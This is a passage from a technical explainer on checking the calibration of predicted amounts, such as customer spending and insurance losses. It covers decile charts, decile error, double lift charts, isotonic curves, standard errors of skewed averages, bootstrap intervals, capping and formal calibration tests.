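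Chen and colleagues grouped WeChat players by their actual spending. Predictions of spending over three days were too high by an average of 344% for the lowest spenders and 50% too low for the highest. They call this a systematic bias, and the model may have one, but a calibrated model would show the same kind of pattern. Grouping the same players by prediction would show how much of the pattern was due to bias. If the company raised its high predictions because of the results grouped by actual spending, it could make a calibrated model's high predictions too high. In the 200-customer example, customers with a prediction of $50 would still spend $50 on average after the company raised their prediction.

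Judging forecasts only on the largest outcomes can also favor exaggerated predictions. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 outcomes with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster made the best possible predictions, with an R² of one third, and another added 2.5 to each of them. Over all the outcomes, the exaggerated predictions had an average error of 2.51, compared with 0.64 for the original ones. But on the largest 5% of outcomes, the exaggerated predictions had the lower average error, 1.16 compared with 1.35. Lerch and colleagues therefore recommend grouping by the forecast.

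Ecologists and hydrologists have argued over the same issue when discussing which variable belongs on which axis. Piñeiro, Perelman and colleagues (2008), in *How to evaluate models*, argue for putting observed values on the vertical axis, because regressing predictions on observations gives a misleading slope. Pauwels, Guyot and Walker (2019), in *Evaluating model results in scatter plots*, argue for putting them on the horizontal axis. Their example is a model of the Zwalm river in Belgium that underestimated high flows and tended to overestimate low ones. The fitted line showed this clearly when observations were on the horizontal axis, but it was close to the diagonal when predictions were, which they thought made the model look better than it was.

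Both observations can be true of the same model. Unless they are perfect, calibrated predictions vary less than outcomes, so on average they are too low for the highest flows. That matters to an engineer who wants simulated flows to have the same extremes as the real river. But someone using a prediction to decide what flow to expect needs the average outcome for that prediction, so Piñeiro and colleagues are right about how to check calibration.

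### When a scatter plot is still useful

Scatter plots show individual cases and how widely they vary, which averages hide. Cattaneo and colleagues show four simulated datasets with very different spreads whose grouped plots are identical. A shop that knows only that a group spent $123 on average can't tell whether everyone spent about $123 or most people spent nothing.

Scatter plots also help find outliers and errors in the data. The $500 gift in the KDD Cup data would stand out on an ordinary scatter plot, and an analyst could check whether it was a real donation or a misplaced decimal point. A vertical line of points with the same prediction might mean that the model gave a default value to everyone with missing information.

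Plots of other variables can also reveal problems that averages by predicted gift could easily miss. *Exploratory Data Analysis*, a study of the KDD Cup data, plots people's gifts against the time since their last donation. Many had apparently donated within the previous 12 months, although the file was supposed to contain only lapsed donors. This may be because the charity counted only direct responses to its letters when deciding who had lapsed.

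A log-scale scatter plot can also check μ in the zero-inflated lognormal model. If the analyst plots the logarithm of each amount against the predicted μ, using only customers who spent something, about half the points should lie on each side of the diagonal. An ordinary calibration plot can check p. Neither plot checks σ directly, so the analyst still needs to check the dollar predictions by comparing averages.

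## How does a decile chart check numerical predictions?

A decile chart replaces the cloud of a scatter plot with ten pairs of averages. To build one for customer spending:

1. Take a set of hold-out customers, with each one's predicted and actual spending over the same period.
2. Sort them from the lowest prediction to the highest, putting customers with equal predictions in random order.
3. Cut the sorted list into ten groups of equal size.
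4. In each group, average the predictions and average the outcomes, including the zeros.
5. Draw the two averages as a pair of bars, from the lowest decile to the highest.

If the predictions are calibrated, the two bars in each pair should be equally tall, apart from chance. Averaging both sides of E[Y | m] = m over the customers in a decile gives

E[Y | decile] = E[m | decile],

so the mean outcome should equal the mean prediction. This works because a customer's decile depends only on the prediction. The reverse doesn't hold, because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a decile, as they did within the groups of bank loans.

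The period has to be the same for everyone. Wang, Liu and Miao, who proposed the chart for customer lifetime value, count what each customer spends in a fixed period after the first purchase, usually one, two or three years. They use whole years to avoid seasonal effects, and they leave out the first purchase because the company wants to predict what the customer will spend after it.

The random order in step 2 matters when many customers share a prediction. Suppose a model predicts $35.50 for everyone, and the file lists customers in order of what they spent last year. If the analyst divides the file into deciles without shuffling it, spending will probably rise from decile to decile, and the model will seem to separate high spenders from low spenders. Insurance Services Office's *And The Winner Is…?* (2018), a set of training slides for actuaries, warns of the same problem in a file of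 homes already sorted by roof type and age.

### An example with 10,000 customers

Suppose a shop has predicted a year's spending for 10,000 customers, so each decile has 1,000:

| Decile | Mean prediction | Mean outcome | Prediction minus outcome | Error as a share of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $3 | −$1 | 33.3% |
| 2 | $4 | $5 | −$1 | 20.0% |
| 3 | $6 | $8 | −$2 | 25.0% |
| 4 | $9 | $10 | −$1 | 10.0% |
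| 5 | $13 | $14 | −$1 | 7.1% |
| 6 | $18 | $19 | −$1 | 5.3% |
| 7 | $26 | $26 | $0 | 0.0% |
| 8 | $40 | $38 | +$2 | 5.3% |
| 9 | $70 | $62 | +$8 | 12.9% |
| 10 | $212 | $170 | +$42 | 24.7% |
| All | $40.00 | $35.50 | +$4.50 | |

The predictions are too low in the six lowest deciles and too high in the three highest, so they are too extreme, like the clinic's predictions of missed appointments. The model also overestimated total spending, predicting $400,000 when the customers spent $355,000. The top decile accounts for $42,000 of that $45,000 difference.

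If the shop pays up to 20% of predicted spending to attract a customer, it will pay up to $42.40 for each customer in the top decile, although their actual spending justifies only $34. In the bottom decile, it will offer at most 40 cents when it could offer 60, and may lose some of those customers to a competitor.

The bottom decile's bars are almost invisible next to the top decile's. Printing the numbers under the bars, or using a log axis for the averages, makes errors at the low end easier to see.

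### Spread, lift and gain

The chart also shows discrimination. Mean spending rises from $3 in the bottom decile to $170 in the top one, so the model separates low spenders from high spenders well. The evidence for this is in the outcome bars. If the predictions contained no information, those bars would all be about $35.50 tall, however much the prediction bars varied.

A lift chart shows the same outcomes as multiples of the average. Customers in the top decile spend 170 / 35.5 = 4.8 times the average, so that decile's lift is 4.8. A gain chart shows cumulative shares of all spending, with the top tenth of customers accounting for 48%, the top two tenths for 65% and the top three tenths for 76%.

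The Gini coefficient summarizes the gain chart as twice the area between the gain curve and the diagonal, where the curve would lie if the customers were in random order. The ten averages give a value of about 0.59. Even a perfect ranking has a Gini coefficient below 1, so Wang, Liu and Miao divide the model's coefficient by the one for a perfect ranking. This normalized Gini coefficient is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. For yes-or-no outcomes, it equals twice the concordance minus 1.

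Like lift and gain, the Gini coefficient depends only on the order of the predictions, so it can't show whether they are the right size.

### The decile error

The decile error is the average of the percentages in the last column:

decile error = (1/10) × Σ |mean prediction − mean outcome| / mean outcome,

where the sum runs over the ten deciles. In the example it is 14.4%.

This average gives every decile the same weight, however little money it involves. The one-dollar miss in the lowest decile adds 3.3 percentage points to the decile error, while the 42-dollar miss in the highest adds only 2.5. If nobody in the lowest decile spends anything, which can easily happen when few customers buy, the formula divides by zero and the decile error is undefined.

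A dollar-weighted version avoids both problems by adding up the errors before dividing:

dollar-weighted error = Σ |mean prediction − mean outcome| / Σ mean outcome.

Here it is 59 / 355 = 16.6%, and the top decile contributes 42 of the 59 dollars.

A change can improve one measure and worsen the other. The shop could correct the total by multiplying every prediction by 355/400, which lowers the top decile's average prediction from $212 to $188. The dollar-weighted error falls from 16.6% to 10.3%. But the predictions in the lowest deciles were already too low, and lowering them further raises the decile error from 14.4% to 18.6%. A shop planning its budget should care more about the dollar-weighted error. The ordinary decile error is more useful if the shop makes separate decisions about customers who spend little, such as how much to bid for an advertisement.

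Like ECE, neither number shows the direction of the errors.

### How the chart entered work on lifetime value

Wang, Liu and Miao used the decile error in 2019 to compare two loss functions, the formulas that measure a model's errors during training. One was the usual squared error, and the other came from the zero-inflated lognormal model, which separates the chance of spending from the amount. They took shopping records from a public competition on the website Kaggle and chose the 20 companies with the most customers. For each company, they trained models on 80% of the new customers and predicted how much the rest would spend over the next 12 months.

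| Type of model | Average decile error with squared error | Average decile error with zero-inflated lognormal loss | Average reduction per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.316 | 0.097 | 68.9% |
| Linear model | 0.270 | 0.102 | 60.0% |

The decile error fell for all 20 companies with both types of model. Discrimination, measured by the normalized Gini coefficient, improved less, rising by an average of 11.4% for the neural networks and 28.6% for the linear models.

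Squared error's poor result is surprising, because the prediction that minimizes it is the mean, which is what a decile chart checks. Training probably went wrong. Wang, Liu and Miao explain that a few very large spenders can make training with squared error unstable, and some of their linear models ranked customers less accurately than sorting them by the size of their first purchase did. They don't report rescaling or otherwise correcting the squared-error predictions afterwards. Doing so might have removed much of the difference in calibration, though not in ranking.

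The gain was smaller on the KDD Cup donations. Over 50 training runs, the new loss had an average decile error of 0.176 and a normalized Gini coefficient of 0.190, compared with 0.210 and 0.184 for squared error. The best of the 50 runs would have raised $15,498 after postage, compared with $14,712 for the winner of the competition. This comparison favors the new loss, because picking the best run requires knowing the outcomes, which the winner had not seen when submitting predictions.

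The formula printed in the paper adds up the ten percentage errors without dividing by ten. The released code shows that the published results are averages. Google's *Lifetime Value prediction for Kaggle Acquire Valued Customer Challenge* (2019), a notebook that runs the experiment for one of the 20 companies, prints these values:

| Decile | Mean prediction | Mean outcome | Error as a share of outcome |
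|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12.66 | $13.68 | 7.5% |
| 2 | $19.33 | $20.31 | 4.8% |
| 3 | $23.20 | $22.73 | 2.1% |
| 4 | $27.42 | $25.44 | 7.8% |
| 5 | $31.11 | $30.96 | 0.5% |
| 6 | $35.17 | $35.22 | 0.1% |
| 7 | $39.99 | $37.13 | 7.7% |
| 8 | $47.48 | $43.70 | 8.7% |
| 9 | $61.09 | $55.14 | 10.8% |
| 10 | $116.39 | $108.95 | 6.8% |

The errors average 5.7%, which matches the 0.057 the paper gives for this company. Anyone who followed the printed formula would get 0.567 and might conclude that the model was ten times worse.

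This is a well-calibrated model, though its predictions are about 5% too high overall. It is much less accurate for individual customers. In every decile, the average absolute error per customer was about as large as the decile's average spending. The model predicted $47.29 for one customer who spent $3.69. The model's normalized Gini coefficient was 0.46, compared with 0.41 from ranking customers by the size of their first purchase.

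The notebook also used the 45,037 hold-out customers to decide when to stop training, so they were not a fully independent test of the predictions. The effect is probably small with so many customers, but using a separate set for the final check would have avoided it.

### How recent papers check lifetime value

Some recent papers on customer value use "calibration" to mean something other than agreement between predictions and outcomes. *Calculating Customer Lifetime Value and Churn using Beta Geometric Negative Binomial* (2025) studies buyers of NFTs, a kind of digital collectible. Its "calibration dataset" is the period used to fit the model, January to May 2022, and its hold-out data run from May to July. On the hold-out data, it reports a mean squared error of 1.25, a mean absolute error of 1.1 and a mean squared logarithmic error of 0.5. These numbers combine miscalibration with the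 ordinary unpredictability of single customers, so a reader can't tell from them whether the predictions were too high or too low on average. Google's notebook similarly calls the first purchase the "calibration value".

A decile chart needs predictions for a definite period, so that they can be compared with observed outcomes. *Estimating Individual Customer Lifetime Values with R* (2026) describes CLVTools, a software package that predicts lifetime value by multiplying a customer's average order value by the expected number of future purchases. It counts purchases over the customer's whole remaining lifetime and gives later ones less weight, so no hold-out period is long enough to check the prediction directly. The package can also produce predictions for a definite period.

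Studies of churn, the loss of existing customers, tend to check only how well a model ranks customers by risk. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) reports that studies that consider practical use at all typically rely on lift charts or on the share of departing customers found in the top decile. It reports no known calibration check on one of the field's standard datasets, which comes from a telephone company. But a company deciding whether to offer a $20 discount needs to know whether about 30% of customers with a predicted 30% risk of leaving actually leave.

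Other papers check only the overall average, which can be accurate even if errors at the two ends of the scale cancel out. Li, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *Billion-user Customer Lifetime Value Prediction*, used data on 180 million new users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, to predict how many days each would be active. For the following year, the average prediction was off by 8.7 days with a zero-inflated lognormal model and by 0.3 days with their own model.

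Li and colleagues also propose a measure called Mutual Gini. They object that the normalized Gini coefficient can be 1 even when the curves for predictions and outcomes cross. This can happen if one curve adds up predicted values and the other actual values. On the gain chart in Wang, Liu and Miao's paper, both curves add up actual spending and differ only in the order of the customers, so the model's curve can't cross above the perfect one.

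Mutual Gini is the area between the two curves, and it is zero if predicted values are as unequal as actual ones. Calibrated predictions usually have a Mutual Gini above zero, because they vary less than outcomes. In the earlier example of 200 customers who spent $100 or nothing, the half with the higher predictions accounted for 83% of predicted spending, but 30% of the customers accounted for all the actual spending. A model could also have a Mutual Gini of zero if it assigned the right set of values to the wrong people.

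### How insurers build the chart

Insurers use the same kind of chart, called a "quantile plot", to check predicted losses. Their groups have equal exposure, meaning the amount of cover provided, instead of equal numbers of policies. One car insured for one year is one car-year of exposure. Suppose two drivers both have a predicted loss of $300 per year. One is insured for a full year and costs $300, while the other is insured for three months and costs $150. Together they cost $450 for 1.25 car-years, or $360 per car-year. Averaging their annual rates of $300 and $600 would give $450, because a simple average counts the three-month policy as heavily as the full-year one.

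The weights depend on what the model predicts. Insurance Services Office recommends weighting by exposure when the model predicts the number of claims or the loss per car-year, and by the number of claims when it predicts the average size of a claim, because a policy without claims provides no data on claim size.

Insurers also often show indexed values, dividing each group's average by the overall average. In an example from Verisk's *And The Winner Is…?* (2016), an earlier set of slides with the same title, the lowest decile has an average loss of $41.10 and an average prediction of $47.23. The overall averages are $100 and $102, so the indexed values are 0.411 and 0.463. Indexing shows how each group compares with the average policy. An insurer can correct the overall level separately by raising or lowering all its premiums.

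But dividing predictions and outcomes by their own averages hides any error in the overall level. In the shop's seventh decile, both averages were $26. The indexed prediction is 26/40 = 0.65 and the indexed outcome is 26/35.5 = 0.73, so a correct prediction now looks too low. In the top decile, the prediction's excess over the outcome shrinks from 25% to 11%. Goldburd and colleagues, in one example, divide both series by the average prediction instead, which keeps an error in the overall level visible.

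Goldburd and colleagues suggest comparing two models' charts on three points: how closely predictions match outcomes, whether actual losses rise steadily from group to group, and how far apart the lowest and highest groups are. In their example, a new model does better than an insurer's current prices on all three. Under the current prices, actual losses range from 0.55 to 1.30 times the average and drop at the sixth decile. Under the new model, they range from 0.40 to 1.60 times the average with no significant reversals, and they are closer to the predictions.

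The choice is harder when the points conflict. Insurance Services Office simulated claims for roof replacement and tested two models on about 600,000 homes, in 20 groups of 30,000. The first model used only the age of the home, and the second used its age and the class of roof. Their charts give these results:

| | Age only | Age and roof class |
|---|---|---|
| Total claims, predicted / actual | 71,720 / 71,382 | 71,471 / 71,382 |
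| Lowest group, predicted / actual | 1,530 / 642 | 51 / 532 |
| Highest group, predicted / actual | 6,743 / 4,060 | 22,288 / 25,763 |
| Average percentage error over the 20 groups | 39% | 55% |
| Error weighted by claims | 27% | 28% |

The age-only model has the lower average percentage error, but the group with its highest predictions has less than 6% of the claims, compared with 36% for the other model. Most insurers would prefer the model that finds the risky homes, and then try to correct its predictions.

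The charts also suggest what is wrong with each model. On the age-only model's chart, actual claims rise until the 14th group and then fall, while the predictions keep rising. The simulation included a risky class of roof that becomes rarer in older homes, and the model can't account for this because age is its only input. The second model's predictions are too low in the first ten groups, too high in the next eight and too low in the last two. It assumes that age raises the log-odds of a claim equally for both classes of roof, but in the simulation the effect was five times as strong for the risky class.

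### Double lift charts

Each model sorts the customers by its own predictions, so the top decile on one model's chart can contain different people from the top decile on another's. This limits comparisons between the charts, because both models can match the outcomes in their own deciles even if one of them misprices many individual policies.

An invented example shows how. An insurer has four equally large types of drivers. Its current prices depend only on age, while a new model also uses mileage:

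| Drivers | Actual average cost | Current prediction | New prediction | New ÷ current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, high mileage | $800 | $600 | $800 | 1.33 |
| Younger, low mileage | $400 | $600 | $400 | 0.67 |
| Older, high mileage | $400 | $300 | $400 | 1.33 |
| Older, low mileage | $200 | $300 | $200 | 0.67 |

The current predictions are calibrated. Drivers predicted to cost $600 cost $600 on average, and those predicted to cost $300 cost $300. The new predictions are calibrated too, so neither chart has any gaps between predicted and actual costs. The new model's chart has more spread, but it doesn't show which drivers' current prices are too high or too low.

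A double lift chart puts both models on the same groups:

1. For each driver, divide one model's prediction by the other's.
2. Sort the drivers by this ratio and cut the list into groups of equal exposure.
3. In each group, average the first model's predictions, the second model's predictions and the actual losses.
4. Plot the three averages, usually indexed, as three lines.

The models disagree most, in percentage terms, about drivers in the lowest and highest groups, so these groups show most clearly which model is right. In the example, drivers with a ratio of 0.67 cost $300 on average, and drivers with a ratio of 1.33 cost $600. The new model predicts both amounts correctly, while the current one predicts $450 in both cases.

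This difference can cost the insurer money. If a competitor adopts the new model, it can charge low-mileage drivers $300 on average instead of $450, and many of them will switch. The first insurer is left with drivers who cost $600 and pay $450. Goldburd and colleagues define a model's lift as its ability to prevent such losses (adverse selection) by charging each customer a fair price.

Sometimes neither model is better on a double lift chart. Suppose one model uses only age and the other uses only mileage, predicting $600 for high-mileage drivers and $300 for low-mileage drivers. For younger drivers with low mileage, the age model predicts $600 and the mileage model predicts $300, but these drivers actually cost $400. When actual losses lie between the two predictions at both ends of the chart, each model uses information that the other lacks, and a model that combines them may do better.

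Loss ratio charts make a similar comparison without making the audience follow three lines. Goldburd and colleagues sort policies into groups by the loss ratio (losses divided by premiums) that the new model predicts, then plot the actual ratio in each group. If the current prices were perfect, every group would have the same ratio. If the insurer in the example charges its current predictions as premiums, the ratio is 67% for low-mileage drivers and 133% for high-mileage ones. The chart tests the current prices against the new model's ranking, but it doesn't test whether the new predictions are the right size.

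### Isotonic curves for means

The choice of ten groups is as arbitrary for amounts as for probabilities. Gneiting and Resin extend the isotonic curve to predicted means, so that the data determine the groups. Their method merges neighboring groups when the average observed amount falls as the predictions rise, just as the method for yes-or-no outcomes does when the observed frequency falls.

The shop's ten averages rise from each decile to the next, so the method would leave them unchanged. An analyst would normally apply it to the 10,000 individual customers instead, which gives more detail. In the Verisk slides' example, the average loss falls from $110.20 in the sixth decile to $110.00 in the seventh, so the method would replace both with their average, $110.10.

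Larger reversals produce long flat stretches. For the roof model that used only age, the method would merge the top nine of the 20 groups into one with a claim rate of 17%, although the average predictions in those groups rise from 12% to 22%. As with probabilities, the flat line does not show that the actual rate falls, so drawing the ordinary chart too is useful.

The isotonic curve also lets us split the mean squared error into the same three parts as the Brier score. For amounts, miscalibration is the average squared distance between the predictions and the curve, discrimination is the average squared distance between the curve and the overall mean outcome, and uncertainty is the variance of the outcomes. If we assign each customer the average prediction and curve value for their decile, the shop's miscalibration is 184 and its discrimination is 2,302, both in squared dollars. Gneiting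 and Resin suggest taking the square root of miscalibration to return to the original units, which gives about $13.60 here. The top decile accounts for 96% of the miscalibration because squaring gives large errors even more weight than the dollar-weighted error does.

Gneiting and Resin also separate out the miscalibration that comes from the overall average. The shop's predictions are $4.50 too high on average, which accounts for about 20 (4.5²) of the miscalibration. The other 164 comes from errors that vary with the prediction. Subtracting $4.50 from every prediction would remove the first part, but it would make the average prediction negative in the two lowest deciles. Gneiting and Resin note that such a shift may make no sense when outcomes have a limit, such as zero.

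A consistency band is harder to draw for a predicted mean than for a probability. A 30% chance of an event is enough information to simulate outcomes, but a predicted mean of $40 is not, because everyone might spend $40, or one customer in 100 might spend $4,000 and the rest nothing. Gneiting and Resin propose adding the model's actual errors at random to its predictions, a solution they call "crude yet viable." This assumes that errors are about the same size whether the prediction is low or high. In Google's data, the root mean squared error was about $34 in the lowest decile and $357 in the highest, so a band made this way would be too wide in the lowest decile and too narrow in the highest.

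## How reliable is a decile average when a few outcomes are very large?

An average over 1,000 customers can depend heavily on one of them. The shop's top decile spent an average of $170 each. If one customer in it spent $20,000, the other 999 averaged about $150. Averaging makes the chart readable but doesn't remove the effect of very large amounts, and the number of them in each decile depends on luck.

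### The standard error of a skewed average

If cases are independent, the standard error of their average is the standard deviation of one case divided by √n. For skewed amounts, that standard deviation can be several times the mean. In the zero-inflated lognormal model, mean spending is p × exp(μ + σ²/2), where p is the chance of spending anything and μ and σ describe the logarithm of the amount. The mean square is

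E[Y²] = p × exp(2μ + 2σ²).

Dividing this by the square of the mean removes μ and leaves exp(σ²)/p. The variance is E[Y²] − E[Y]², so as a multiple of the squared mean it is exp(σ²)/p − 1. For the average of n customers, we divide this by n and take the square root:

relative standard error = √( (exp(σ²)/p − 1) / n ).

"Relative" means as a share of the mean. With p = 0.4, σ = 1.5 and n = 1,000, it is √((9.49/0.4 − 1)/1000) = 0.15, or 15%. The share of customers who spend anything is much easier to estimate, with a relative standard error of only 4%. Here are the results for other groups of 1,000:

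| Share who spend anything | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4% | 9% | 23% |
| 40% | 8% | 15% | 37% |
| 5% | 23% | 43% | 104% |

The formula assumes that everyone in the group has the same expected spending. If predictions vary within the group, the standard error is larger, by about 12% when the standard deviation of the predictions is half their mean.

Suppose the shop's top decile has p = 0.4 and σ = 1.5. If its average prediction of $212 is right, the standard error of the average outcome is about $32, so the $42 gap is 1.3 standard errors. The normal curve gives a 9% chance of an average this low or lower, and a more exact calculation that allows for the skew gives about 6%. The chart is therefore weak evidence that the shop overpays for its best customers. If the other deciles have the same p and σ, the $45,000 gap in total spending is also about 1.3 standard errors,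 because most of the uncertainty in the total comes from the top decile.

An analyst can also estimate the standard error without assuming a distribution, by dividing a decile's root mean squared error by √n. In Google's notebook, each decile had about 4,500 customers. The top decile's root mean squared error of $357 gives a standard error of $5.30, so its gap of $7.44 is 1.4 standard errors. The lowest decile's gap was $1.02, but its standard error was about $0.51, so its gap is about 2 standard errors and is stronger evidence of miscalibration.

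### The noise floor of the decile error

Chance inflates the decile error just as it inflates ECE. If every decile had a relative standard error of 15%, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average decile error of about 0.80 × 15% = 12%, varying by about three percentage points from one sample to the next. The shop's decile error of 14.4% is within that range.

The real floor is probably higher, because fewer customers in the low deciles buy anything. If only 5% of the lowest decile buys, that decile would be off by about 35% on average. A published decile error is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of customers and how much their spending varies.

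The order of the shop's errors is better evidence than their size. The predictions were too low in the six lowest deciles, right in the seventh and too high in the top three. If a coin toss decided the direction of each of the nine errors, the direction would change at most once in only 18 of 512 possible sequences, or 3.5%. This is a rough calculation made after seeing the chart, but it suggests that the predictions really are too extreme.

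### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap can put an interval around each outcome bar. It draws many samples of 1,000 customers from the decile, with replacement, and bases the interval on the average spending in each sample.

A bootstrap interval for a decile average works well when no single case has much effect on the average. In a decile of 1,000 customers, one who spent $20,000 adds $20 to the average each time they appear in a bootstrap sample. That customer is missing from 37% of the samples and appears at least twice in 26% of them, so the width of the interval depends heavily on one person.

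A bigger problem is that the bootstrap can't draw customers who aren't in the data. Take the earlier group of 1,000 customers with a correct prediction of $123. More than half of the variance in their spending comes from customers who spend over $8,000, but about half of such groups include no one who spends that much. Those groups have averages about 8% too low, and the relative standard error estimated from their data is about 10% instead of 15%. Their bootstrap intervals are therefore too low and too narrow, which can make a calibrated prediction look too high.

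Lognormal amounts have a finite variance, so the bootstrap works if the sample is large enough. If the tails are so heavy that the variance is infinite, the bootstrap is unreliable at any sample size, because the largest outcomes continue to dominate the error in the average.

### Changing the groups and adding data

Fewer groups give steadier averages. With five groups of 2,000 instead of ten of 1,000, the relative standard error falls from 15% to 11%. However, errors can cancel within the wider groups.

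Using groups of different sizes can improve precision where it's needed. At the same σ, a group in which 5% of customers buy needs about eight times as many people as one in which 40% buy to have the same relative standard error, so it makes sense to merge the low deciles and keep the top one separate. Merging the shop's eight lowest deciles gives an average prediction of $14.75 and an average outcome of $15.38, an error of only 4%. But merging hides a larger error in the lowest decile, where the predictions were a third too low.

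Splitting the top decile does the opposite. The shop might still want to split it to find where its $42 error comes from, because the decile contains customers with very different predictions and accounts for nearly half of all spending. Suppose the 500 customers with the highest predictions have an average prediction of $300 and spend an average of $218, while the other 500 have an average prediction of $124 and spend an average of $122. Almost all of the error then seems to come from the top 5% of customers. But with only 500 customers, the relative standard error is 21%, or $64, so the $82 gap is still only 1.3 standard errors, and the split hasn't made the evidence any stronger.

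More data would help without hiding anything, but the shop would need a lot of it. For the original $42 gap to reach two standard errors, the top decile would need about 2,300 customers. A relative standard error of 5% would take about 9,100 customers per decile, or 91,000 hold-out customers in all. The shop could combine several years of data, but customers from earlier years may have behaved differently. It could also use cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and predicts each part with a model fitted to the others. Every customer then counts as hold-out data, but this checks several slightly different models instead of the one the shop will use.

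### Capping large outcomes

Capping replaces every outcome above a limit with the limit itself. For the group with a correct prediction of $123, a cap of $1,000 cuts the relative standard error from 15% to 7%. But it also removes the 28% of expected spending that lies above the cap, which lowers the true mean from $123 to $88 and makes a perfectly calibrated prediction look 40% too high.

If outcomes are capped at $1,000, the analyst has to compare them with the predicted mean of capped spending. Capping the predictions instead doesn't work, because it would leave a prediction of $123 unchanged. The analyst can calculate the mean of capped spending from the zero-inflated lognormal model, but not from a model that predicts only mean uncapped spending.

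With a cap, even a fair comparison checks only the spending below it, so it helps to also count the customers who spend more than $1,000. The model expects about 25 of these 1,000 customers to do so, with a standard error of 5, so a count of 45 would clearly be a warning. The count doesn't show how far above $1,000 they went. As with the grouping, the analyst should choose the cap before looking at the outcomes.

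### Bands for the whole curve

Checking ten separate error bars produces extra false alarms. Delong, Gatti and Wüthrich (2025) avoid these in *Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family* by constructing a band that contains all the true means at once with at least 95% probability. The analyst rejects calibration if any prediction falls outside the band.

In the exponential dispersion family of distributions, the variance of an outcome is a function of its mean, multiplied by a number called the dispersion. The family includes the Poisson distribution, used for numbers of claims, and the gamma distribution, often used for claim sizes. The variance is proportional to the mean for Poisson outcomes and to the square of the mean for gamma outcomes.

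The method works like this:

1. Sort the cases by prediction, and assume that their true means never fall in that order.
2. Take any run of neighboring cases and average their outcomes. A high average implies a lower limit for the mean of the last case in the run, and for all later cases. A low average implies an upper limit for the first case and all earlier ones.
3. Do this for every possible run, and give each case the tightest limits that apply to it.

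For all the limits to hold together, each one has to be very cautious. With 1,000 cases there are 500,500 runs, and each limit may fail with a probability of only about 1 in 20 million. The bands are therefore wide. Delong and colleagues tested them on 1,000 simulated gamma outcomes with true means of 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15. They kept the predictions at these means, raised some or all of the outcomes, and counted how often the band led to a rejection:

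| Change to the outcomes | 1,000 separate cases | Merged into six groups |
|---|---|---|
| None (calibrated) | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| All raised by 0.5 | 29.1% | 99.5% |
| All raised by 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Only those with mean 15 raised by 0.5 | 0.3% | 20.3% |
| Only those with mean 15 raised by 1 | 27.0% | 91.7% |

Merging helps because six groups have only 21 runs. Merging was safe here because everyone in a group had the same true mean. With real predictions, the means are only approximately equal, so the 95% guarantee no longer strictly holds. Errors at the top of the range were the hardest to detect, even though these outcomes varied far less than customer spending. Their standard deviation was at most 18% of the mean, compared with about 480% in the lognormal example.

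The bands were also applied to 678,007 French car insurance policies with 26,383 claims. A Poisson regression on the drivers' characteristics predicted between 0.024 and 1.292 claims per year. With the policies merged into 5,000 groups, some predictions fell outside the band, so the regression failed the test. Policies with predictions below 0.2 made up 97.5% of the insured time, so the band was narrow for those predictions and wide for higher ones. Isotonic recalibration brought every prediction inside the band, but this is weak evidence that it worked because the recalibration used the same claims as the band.

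The same band can also provide evidence that predictions are well calibrated. If the whole band for some predictions lies within a tolerance the insurer chose beforehand, the insurer can conclude that those predictions are close to the true means.

These conclusions depend on the assumed order and on the dispersion. If the predictions rank the cases wrongly, the band may miss the true means, and its lower limit can even exceed its upper one. The dispersion usually has to be estimated from the squared errors, and an estimate that is too low makes the band too narrow. When outcomes are very skewed, a few cases dominate that estimate too.

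### Lorenz and concentration curves

Another approach sorts customers from the lowest prediction to the highest and compares two curves. The Lorenz curve shows the cumulative share of predicted spending, and the concentration curve shows the cumulative share of actual spending. If the predictions are calibrated, the curves differ only by chance, because each group of customers with similar predictions should account for the same share of both. In the shop's data, the nine lowest deciles account for 47% of predicted spending but 52% of actual spending.

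Denuit, Huyghe and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for auto-calibration with Lorenz and Concentration curves*, turn this comparison into a formal test. ("Auto-calibration" is the usual insurance term for calibration as the word is used here.) Both curves show shares, so doubling every prediction would change neither, and the predicted and observed totals need to be compared separately. The signed area between the curves can also be zero for a miscalibrated model, if the curves cross and the areas on either side cancel.

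For this test, the analyst has to simulate how far apart the curves would be by chance alone, because there is no simple formula for it. *Auto-Calibration Tests for Discrete Finite Regression Functions* (2024) offers simpler tests for models that give only a limited number of different predictions, such as those of an insurer with a fixed set of price classes. These tests rely on the gap in each class being approximately normally distributed in large samples.

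### A test that splits the data

In October 2025, Delong and Wüthrich (2025), in *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates*, proposed a test that needs no simulation to decide when to reject calibration. It extends the safe Hosmer–Lemeshow test, the bet against calibration, from yes-or-no outcomes to the exponential dispersion family:

1. Split the hold-out data at random into two halves.
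2. Fit an isotonic curve to the first half, which gives a corrected version of every prediction.
3. In the second half, calculate how many times more probable the outcomes are under the corrected predictions than under the original ones.
4. Repeat with many random splits and average the ratios. Reject calibration if the average is at least 20.

If the original predictions are right, the ratio averages 1. Since the ratio is never negative, it can reach 20 no more than 5% of the time, because otherwise those cases alone would raise the average above 1. So the false-alarm rate is at most 5% for any sample size.

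The price is lower power. Delong and Wüthrich simulated insurance claims with an average of about 0.075 per driver per year, and moved every prediction towards the average by 10%, 20% or 30%. The test detected the error this often:

| Policies | Moved 10% | Moved 20% | Moved 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3% | 22% | 61% |
| 20,000 | 6% | 49% | 94% |
| 50,000 | 21% | 96% | 100% |

The false-alarm rate was only about 0.5%, so the test is much stricter than necessary. With 50,000 policies, a conventional likelihood-ratio test with a threshold set by simulation detected the 10% shift about 60% of the time.

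The guarantee also requires the right distribution, a known dispersion and predictions that rank every individual's true mean correctly. The last condition is stricter than calibration. If two equally common kinds of customers average $20 and $80, a model that predicts $50 for both is calibrated, but the guarantee doesn't cover it. Moderate violations of these conditions did little harm in the simulations. When the true dispersion was 1.5 and the test used 1, the false alarm rate rose but stayed below 5%.

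*Assessing model calibration with boosting trees* (2026) constructs a test for errors using a second, more flexible model. This model consists of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It can use all the information about a customer, while an isotonic curve uses only the original prediction.

### Which methods cover lognormal amounts?

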